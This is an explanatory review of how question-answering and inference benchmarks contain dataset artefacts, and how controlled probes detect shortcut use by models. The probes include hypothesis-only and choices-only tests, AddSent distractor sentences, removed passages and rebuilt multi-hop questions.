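# Do question-answering models learn the intended skill or exploit dataset artefacts? What controlled probes show

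## Question-answering benchmarks and dataset artefacts

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Researchers score a model's answers and commonly treat the score as a measure of an ability such as reading or scientific reasoning. This is valid only if a model needs the ability to score highly. Many datasets contain patterns that give answers away, and a model that has learned these patterns can score as well as one that has the ability.

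### Formats and scores

Most benchmarks use one of three formats. In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and has to pick out the words that answer the question. The best-known example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). In one paragraph, precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

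A multiple-choice item has one right option and a few wrong ones, called distractors. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 such items from school science tests for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13 and released them as ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. In one item, pupils must choose which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature.

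In closed-book question answering, the model sees only the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates the format with a question about when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, to which the model has to answer "January 1882".

For multiple choice the usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Free or extracted answers need something more forgiving, because two people may word the same answer differently. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer once punctuation and articles are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced):

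F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the model has given four words, not counting "the", and two of them are in the reference. Precision is therefore 0.5 and recall is 1, which makes F1 0.67, while exact match is zero. Such differences account for most of the gap between the two human scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues report for SQuAD, 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

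Strict marking can also understate what a model knows. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 closed-book answers that exact match had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. Another 20 were correct but worded differently from the reference answer, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were answers to questions that had no definite answer without a date or a source article. After correcting for these cases, they raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

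### Pre-training, fine-tuning and stored knowledge

Since 2018, most question-answering models have gone through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as questions paired with their answers.

- BERT, from Google, learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides; Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all.
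- RoBERTa is BERT with its pre-training redone under better settings, after Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained".
- T5, also from Google, takes text in and writes text out, so it can generate an answer where BERT can only mark one in a passage; its largest version has about 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

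Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to an F1 of 91.0% on SQuAD's development questions in about 30 minutes on a single Google accelerator. Fine-tuning is also the stage at which a model can most easily learn patterns specific to one dataset, because the training and test questions usually come from the same writers following the same instructions. Today's large language models mostly answer from a prompt without this step, so they have less opportunity to learn one dataset's patterns. They can still learn some, since the web text they are trained on may include the benchmark.

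After pre-training, a model can draw on parametric knowledge, which it stored in its weights during training, and contextual knowledge, which the passage or prompt supplies. Closed-book tests measure parametric knowledge. Roberts and colleagues found that it grows with model size. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, T5's score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion.

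When a model is given a passage, a correct answer may come from the passage or from what the model learned in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions without the passage, while a counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 1.9%. Passages still help, even when the model has seen them before. In *NanoKnow* (2026), giving models passages from their own pre-training data raised accuracy sharply at every model size, although the relative gain shrank as the models grew. A model may therefore have trained on a text and still be unable to recall its contents without seeing it again.

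### Artefacts and shortcuts

A dataset artefact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer but is not part of the skill being tested. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that exploits an artefact and fails where the artefact is absent. A dataset can contain many artefacts that a given model never uses.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate shortcut learning with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Both rules fit the training data equally well. They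 would also both give the right answers on an ordinary test set, split off at random from the same data, so such a test could not have exposed the problem. Exposing it took an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data of a different origin from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues add that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", because somebody has to decide that shape is what counts.

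Artefacts in question-answering datasets mostly come from the people who write and collect the items. The best-documented case is from a related task, natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might be true or false (neutral). For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), crowdworkers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The example caption in their guidelines described two dogs running through a field. The entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral hypothesis had some puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch.

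Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of that example throughout the dataset. Workers wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors", or by dropping a number. They wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used negation or described the person in the caption as asleep, which rules out nearly any activity. They also often mentioned cats, because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length differed between labels too. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. The problem is that these patterns are unevenly distributed across the labels, even though the individual sentences are not mistakes.

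A program can also answer some exam questions from word associations alone. Clark and colleagues ran one on ARC that picks the option whose words are most strongly associated with the question's words. It measures association by how much more often than chance the words appear near each other in a large collection of web text. The program answers the barometer question correctly because "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together, without any representation of what an instrument does. Whether this counts as an artefact is debatable, since the words appear together because barometers measure pressure, but the question doesn't test reasoning. Clark and colleagues therefore set apart a Challenge Set of 2,590 questions that both this program and a simple search engine got wrong.

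### The partial-input test

If the hypotheses in SNLI contain clues to their labels, a classifier should be able to guess the labels without seeing the premises. Two groups tested this in 2018, using an early and influential form of the partial-input test, in which the model sees only part of each item.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone, once for SNLI and once for MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a successor to SNLI with more varied sources and two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from other genres. In each test set, they called the items that fastText labelled correctly "Easy" and the rest "Hard". They then tested three full models, which saw premise and hypothesis together, on both parts. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the full model is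 DIIN, the strongest of the three.

| Test set | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only | Full model | Full model, Easy | Full model, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, same genres | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The hypothesis-only column shows that two thirds of SNLI can be solved from the hypothesis alone. It does not show whether the full models solved it that way, which the last two columns address. DIIN's accuracy falls by about 20 points on Hard items, which suggests that it relied on the same clues. Yet its 72.7% on those items is far above the third expected from guessing, so DIIN either had some of the intended skill or had found subtler clues that a bag of words misses. The split cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

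Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural classifier on ten datasets. On SNLI it reached 69.0% from the hypothesis alone. It clearly beat the most frequent label on six of the ten, and on the other four it gained nothing, so the weakness is common but not universal. To find the clues they computed, for each word w and label l, the proportion of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

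p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Some words in SNLI hypotheses strongly indicate the label. In the hypotheses analysed, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 95% of the occurrences of "sleeps" were also in contradictions.

Poliak and colleagues also saw that a model may succeed on partial input for a legitimate reason. One of their datasets tests whether the participants in an event have certain properties. Their classifier could tell that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not, which is knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset. It scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. A high partial-input score shows that an item can be answered without the missing part, but not what the model used instead. The same problem arises with multiple-choice tests, where researchers have since shown language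 models the options without the question.

Removing artefacts from a finished dataset is harder than finding them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would turn the word into a clue for the other two classes. Replacing human writers with language models doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied the test to hypotheses written by large language models, and simple classifiers again predicted the labels with high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing patterns of their own. Researchers still study SNLI's original clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and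 "never" are still the top words for contradiction.

An invented example shows how much a shortcut can be worth on a multiple-choice test. Take four options per question and a shortcut that solves 40% of the items. On the remaining 60% the model guesses and is right a quarter of the time. Its expected score is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

or 55%, with no skill at all. Set against the 25% that pure guessing earns, this looks like substantial ability. The sensible comparison is with 55%, which is why Poliak and colleagues urged that new datasets come with a partial-input score. The same formula, run backwards on the 67% for SNLI with its three labels, puts the share of items that the clues decide at about half, on the rough assumption that a clue either settles an item or is no help.

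### Construct validity

Psychologists cannot observe a personality trait directly, so they ask whether a questionnaire measures the trait it claims to measure, a property called construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that benchmarks need the same separation between score and capability, because people who rely on a system care whether it can do mathematics, and a mathematics benchmark matters to them only as evidence of that. Dataset artefacts, marking errors and prior exposure to the test can each make a score poor evidence of capability.

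*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of how benchmark makers handle this issue. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts read those by hand, kept 445 benchmarks and recorded what each one claimed to measure and the tasks and scores it used.

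Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Readily available data supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in a further 27.0%. Of all the benchmarks, 42.6% reused material from earlier ones, along with any artefacts it contained. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

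These percentages describe what authors reported. A benchmark may be sound even if its makers never discussed validity, and may contain many clues to the answers even if they did. The coding also involved judgement. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, Bean and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, nearly half of the benchmarks at the field's main venues came with no argument that the score measured what its name implied.

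Showing that a model has the intended skill takes an experiment, and what the experiment can establish depends on what was held fixed, what was varied, and what result would have shown the skill. The SNLI studies kept the hypotheses and their labels but removed the premises. If accuracy had dropped to about 34%, the rate for always giving the most frequent label, a high score with the premises restored would have been good evidence of inference, but accuracy was still 67%. Later studies rewrote passages, hid questions, or generated new items from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the result that would show the skill is different for each of these changes.

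## Reading comprehension with the passage altered or removed

A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it. To test whether models rely on this shortcut or understand the passage, researchers have changed passages in ways that should not affect a reader's answer, or removed text that a reader would need.

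### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs without changing the question or the correct answer. One paragraph describes the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl, and the question asks which of them was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", which concerns a different player, number and game. BiDAF, one of the stronger published systems of the time, changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

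Their procedure, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works as follows.

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites from WordNet, and names and numbers with similar ones, which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
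3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

AddSent then tests the model on each remaining version and keeps the one on which the model's answer scores lowest. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

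Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, largely because the test keeps the worst result from five versions and somebody is likely to get one of them wrong. Jia and Liang therefore also ran a milder variant that adds one approved sentence at random. People lost only 3.4 points on it, while the 16 models lost nearly 29 points, averaging about 47%.

The wrong answers are more informative than the size of the drop. Jia and Liang examined the questions that four models answered correctly before AddSent and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases the new answer came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The best BiDAF system also did better when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Both findings fit a model that matches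 words. Few of the failures were due to faulty added sentences, since a manual check of 100 failures found only one sentence that a reader could take as answering the question.

In another variant, a search program assembled ten English words into whatever nonsense sequence lowered the model's score most, and average F1 across the four models fell to 6.7%.

Training on such examples can raise a model's score but may teach it another shortcut. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with sentences from the first three steps of AddSent, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", the retrained model scored 39.2%, hardly better than the original's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers. *Robust Machine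 Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) blocked both shortcuts by putting the added sentence in random places and varying the fake answers. The models still needed extra input features that marked how words relate in meaning to handle changes such as "domestic" to "foreign".

### The question alone or the passage alone

Shortly after the SNLI studies, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the partial-input test to reading comprehension in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They trained published models on versions of five datasets in which either the question or the passage carried no information. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. For example, when SQuAD asks what causes precipitation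 to fall, the question-only model gets that question and a string of random words containing "gravity" and the answers to other questions. The passage-only model gets the real paragraph with a question unrelated to the answer.

The figures below for four of the datasets are accuracies in per cent, except those for SQuAD, which are F1 scores. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and asks for the word missing from the next one, chosen from ten candidates.

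| Dataset and missing item | Full model | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, words from the paragraph | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN, name in a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, person in a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
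| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

For verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the story than with it. The last two rows come from a weaker model than the other rows, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Kaushik and Lipton also found that models often scored about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all of them. One model scored 22.6% on names with the whole passage and 22.8% with only the last sentence, although its score on common nouns dropped from 31.6% to 24.8%.

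The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that a program generates from templates. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of them, and on one task a question-only model scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model. The news datasets treat names differently, which probably matters. CNN replaces names with neutral markers, so a model cannot learn facts about particular people from the training set. Who-did-What keeps the names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised what is associated with each person.

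SQuAD does best in this comparison, and Kaushik and Lipton called it "unusually carefully-designed". Yet a year earlier, Jia and Liang had more than halved the scores of SQuAD models by adding one sentence to each passage. These results are compatible because models need both the question and the passage to match words between them, so removing either one prevents this shortcut as well as comprehension. A low score on partial input is therefore good evidence against clues within the question or the passage alone, but it cannot rule out clues in how the two resemble each other.

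### Questions meant to need two facts

One way to defeat simple word matching is to ask questions that no single sentence answers. For HotpotQA, released in 2018, crowdworkers wrote questions meant to need two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model receives both, mixed with eight decoy paragraphs that a search program chose because their wording resembles the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One of its two source paragraphs says that the reserve protects bonobos, and the other says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee.

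Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, noticed that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. To find out how common this is, they built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It runs BERT on the question with each paragraph separately, producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The model then takes the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It reached 67.1 F1, while the best published system at the time had 69.8 on the official test set. When they cut each question down to five words, starting from a question word such as "what" or "who", the model still scored 52.1.

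People can also answer many bridge questions, which link two paragraphs through a shared entity, without seeing one of those paragraphs. Graduate students answered 200 of these questions. A group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1, and a second group scored 82.1 with one of the two needed paragraphs withheld.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to see why. Only 27 needed both facts. In 35, as with the bonobo, the decoys were too weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the type of thing the question asked for. Another 26 included unnecessary detail. One asks which industrialist, "the father of modern American shipbuilding", founded Kaiser Ventures, but the description isn't needed because the company had only one founder. Eight questions never required more than one fact, and the last four had faulty answers. Comparison questions were harder to answer from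 one paragraph. On items such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", the one-paragraph model scored close to chance.

Better decoys may not be enough to fix the 35. Min and colleagues used the model to select, from 50 candidates per question, the eight paragraphs most likely to mislead it, and its F1 fell to 46.8. After they retrained it on questions with such decoys, its F1 recovered to 60.1. As with BiDAF, the model adapted to the new test without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure, an ability this model could not have had.

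The experiment shows that one paragraph is often enough to answer a HotpotQA question. How the leading HotpotQA systems, which could combine paragraphs, reached their answers is a separate question, as was whether DIIN used the clues in SNLI.

### Out-of-distribution tests as evidence

Each of these experiments required a lot of work and a prior suspicion about a particular shortcut. Researchers far more often use an easier method, the out-of-distribution test, in the hope that any quirks a model has learned from its training data will fail on other datasets. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded question-answering models on the sharing site Hugging Face, by accuracy on five other datasets and, separately, by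 how little they relied on known shortcuts.

To measure reliance they used a method from *Think Twice* (2023). It splits SQuAD's validation questions into those that a given shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and compares the model's accuracy on the two groups:

reliance = (accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works

A model with 90% on the first group and 81% on the second would have a reliance of 0.10, or 10%. Štefánik and colleagues did this for five shortcuts:

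- **Question-word distance:** the answer is close to words from the question.
- **Shared words:** the answer itself contains words from the question.
- **Keyword match:** rare words link the question and the answer.
- **Entity match:** the answer is the first thing in the passage of the type asked for, such as the first person for "who".
- **Answer length:** the answer has a typical number of words.

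Average reliance on the five ranged from 3.6% for a large ELECTRA model to 7.2% for BERT. Most of it came from answer length (10% to 17%) and question-word distance (4% to 12%), the latter being the weakness that Jia and Liang had exploited. Reliance on each of the other three was below 4% for every model.

Štefánik and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first column of figures below gives τ between the ranking of models by accuracy on a dataset and their ranking by average reliance, lowest first. For the second column, the researchers trained a RoBERTa model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts, in per cent.

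| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on the order of about 41 pairs. A τ of 0.09 means that they agree on about 25, little better than chance. Natural Questions and SearchQA, both popular for this purpose, are thus much weaker indicators of reliance on shortcuts than SQuAD's own validation set. Choosing the top model on either Natural Questions or NewsQA would select a T5 model whose average reliance is 4.7%, against 3.6% for the least reliant of the ten.

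An out-of-distribution test can miss a shortcut when the new dataset contains the same artefact. Suppose a model picks whatever phrase of the right type is nearest to the question's words. If answers in the second dataset also tend to be close to those words, the model will still score well and appear to have learned to read. Such overlap seems widespread, judging by the second column of figures, because models trained on any of these datasets relied to some degree on SQuAD's shortcuts. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) also supports this. It compared how easily models learn three shortcuts and found that the answer's position in the passage was the easiest to learn on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

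Overlap can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on TriviaQA depend heavily on the shortcuts, yet TriviaQA is also the best of the six datasets at ranking other models by their reliance on them. Štefánik and colleagues looked for a property that would explain both columns and did not find one. They suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions measure how well a model handles their unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of text. General ability may also contribute, since larger models tend to score higher everywhere and rely less on shortcuts. That would produce some agreement even with a test that could not detect shortcuts.

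The correlations are rough because they come from only ten models, and the study reports the TriviaQA figure as 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another. Questions on which a shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a long answer gives a model more chances to get a boundary wrong, so part of the measured reliance on answer length may be due to difficulty. All ten models are small by current standards and trained on SQuAD, and most were built to extract a span from a passage, so the correlations do not carry over to large language models that answer from a prompt. The reasoning about shared artefacts still applies to those models because it depends only on the datasets.

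### Distracting text and current models

No published test repeats the original AddSent test on the models of 2026, but several recent experiments add misleading text to a prompt. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) used an automated search to find short, coherent additions that cause errors, and these misled even the most advanced models of early 2025. Fine-tuning on such cases helped more than changing the prompt, which had little effect. Like AddSent, the search selects the additions that cause the most errors, so its results describe a worst case.

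How much a distracting document lowers accuracy depends mostly on how closely it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped distracting documents by similarity to the question and gave them to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more. Longer distracting documents did not make them write more, which suggests that the extra steps dealt with text that the models wrongly treated as evidence.

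*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested whether models could find one relevant passage among many others, which were either closely related to the question or filler, such as "The grass is green" repeated. It kept the total length fixed and gradually raised the share of related passages. Across most models and datasets, raising that share from zero to 10% caused far more than a tenth of the total drop in performance.

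Irrelevant text that does not compete for the answer is much less of a problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on four-step deductions with irrelevant rules added to the prompt. Most were stable with 32 extra rules. Several, including a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, made no errors with 128, although a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Formal deduction is only loosely comparable to reading, but the results suggest that irrelevant text no longer affects current models much, while the near-matches that Jia and Liang tested still mislead them, though less than they misled earlier models.

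### Missing passages and current models

A high score on the question-only test is no longer a sign that the dataset contains clues, because a language model may already know the answer. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton's SQuAD model had little to use apart from patterns in the training questions, and it scored 4.0 F1. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the share of the same SQuAD questions that ordinary models answered without the passage rose with size, from 11.2% at 135 million parameters to 33.1% at 1 billion.

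Whether recall spoils a benchmark depends on its subject. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested models on questions about Mexican regulations, all from public documents that could have been in their training data. The models answered 97–100% correctly with the relevant text and 16–36% without it, so recall explains only a minority of the correct answers. The prompt allowed models to decline, however, so low scores without the text may partly reflect models declining questions they could have answered correctly. On a separate set of questions without evidence, two of ten models gained 11 to 13 points when the prompt required an answer.

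Scores obtained without the passage also need to be corrected for lucky guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested six frontier models on questions about a document collection without showing them the documents, and told them to guess when unsure. Lucky guesses on yes/no and either-or questions would account for about 3% of the whole test. The models scored above 50% on those questions, so they knew some of the answers.

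Dataset makers can prevent models from answering from memory by inventing the facts. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) started from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four facts, and replaced the people and places along each chain of facts with fictional ones. Without the passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Qwen model both scored 0.00 on exact match. Yun and colleagues also added decoy chains, which branch off the correct chain at different steps and lead to wrong answers of the right type. Adding the decoys to the fictional passages lowered exact match from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24.8% to 19.3% for the Qwen model. Scores differed more by question length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.8 F1 on two-fact questions and 36.1 on four-fact ones, but the longer questions also come with more decoys, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yun and colleagues acknowledge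 that a language model wrote the new passages and may have left stylistic clues in them.

### Two-fact questions with the shortcuts removed

Min and colleagues had shown that one paragraph is often enough to answer a question, but not that models given every paragraph relied on just one. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models do. They took questions that a model answers correctly with the full text, removed the evidence for one step at a time and asked again. Their behavioural necessity rate is the share of deletions after which the model no longer gives the right answer, averaged over questions. A two-fact question scores 50% if only one of the two deletions stops the model from answering correctly.

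The table gives averages, in per cent, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another dataset of questions that require combining information from more than one Wikipedia page.

| Dataset | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one fact removed | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

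The drop is small, but it is due to the missing evidence, because removing the same amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference. On HotpotQA, correct answers stayed correct after five in six deletions. Weak decoys alone are unlikely to explain this. In a bridge question, one of the two deletions removes the sentences that state the answer, so a model with no other source should fail after it, and only about 50% of correct answers should survive. The models must often have got the answer from memory or from the remaining text. Success on HotpotQA is therefore now weaker evidence that a model combines facts than it was in 2019.

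Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions so that no step could be skipped. They renamed the people and things in each chain, split some facts into two statements that are useless alone, and added complete chains of facts leading to other answers. In their example, the question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, which is on display at Harbor Museum. The altered text also mentions one by his nephew, on display at West Museum. A model that looks for any museum now finds two and needs the family relationship to choose between them.

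Rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions raised the necessity rate from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of them correctly. To isolate the effect of each change, Tao and colleagues added the changes in stages on 73 questions. They compared the three current models with six earlier ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | Necessity rate, current models |
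|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and split facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with one strict rival path per step or more | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with further rival paths | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The earlier models lost more than two thirds of their accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 71.2% to 16.4%. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a consistent finding from other work that multi-step performance fell by nearly a factor of three without direct associations between question and answer. The current models lost 12 points. They answer most of the rebuilt questions but fail when almost any fact is missing, which is about as direct as behavioural evidence of combining facts can be. The same models mostly did not need to combine facts on the original questions, so their 94.9% accuracy there was little evidence of whether they could.

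About two thirds of the remaining wrong answers on the 790 questions were exactly the endpoint of a rival path, much as BiDAF's wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Deleting a piece of text shows whether a model can still give the same answer without it, but a model that relies on the text might not use it in the intended way. The rebuilt questions are also artificial, with invented names and planned chains. Tao and colleagues also found that some of MuSiQue's difficulty was unrelated to reasoning. They dropped seven of an initial 80 questions as faulty, including one that asks which county borders another, where only one of several neighbours is counted as correct.

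Current models differ far more on long documents than on short passages. Tao and colleagues built 216 further questions into texts of up to 575,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared 16 models on these and on the LongBench v2 questions that served as templates, all in multiple-choice form. The models scored within 14 points of one another on the originals, but 59 points apart on the new questions, from 35.2% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 94.4% for Claude Opus 5.

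## Multiple-choice questions without the question or without the options

Researchers can test a model on multiple-choice items with either the question or the options removed. A model that picks the right option without seeing the question has either memorised the item or used information in the options. If a model does worse when it sees the question without the options, part of its usual score depended on having options to choose from. Several groups have run these tests on large language models since 2024. They agree that the effects are large but disagree about how much these effects undermine the benchmarks.

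### Choices-only accuracy in the models of 2023

Researchers testing SNLI in 2018 had to train a classifier on the partial input, but Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, needed only a prompt. They gave four open-weight models the answer options without the questions from three benchmarks: ARC; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, choices-only accuracy was significantly higher than always giving the most frequent letter, which is correct about 25% of the time. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, with an accuracy of 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote its distractors, so a difference in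 style may reveal the correct answers.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with memorisation. They gave models each question without useful options and asked for the letter of the right answer. The options were all replaced with the right answer, left blank or removed, so only a model that had memorised the item could identify the letter. With these prompts, models did better than always choosing the most frequent letter in only one case, and then only slightly. This is evidence against memorisation of items exactly as printed, but a model trained on the same items with the options reordered would also have failed the test.

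Another possibility was that an option can look right or wrong on its own, for instance because options containing "not" are often wrong. The researchers showed models each option alone and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted m options and the right one was among them, it scored 1/m, the chance of picking the right one from that group at random. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single endings, as one would expect if an ending's style shows whether it is correct.

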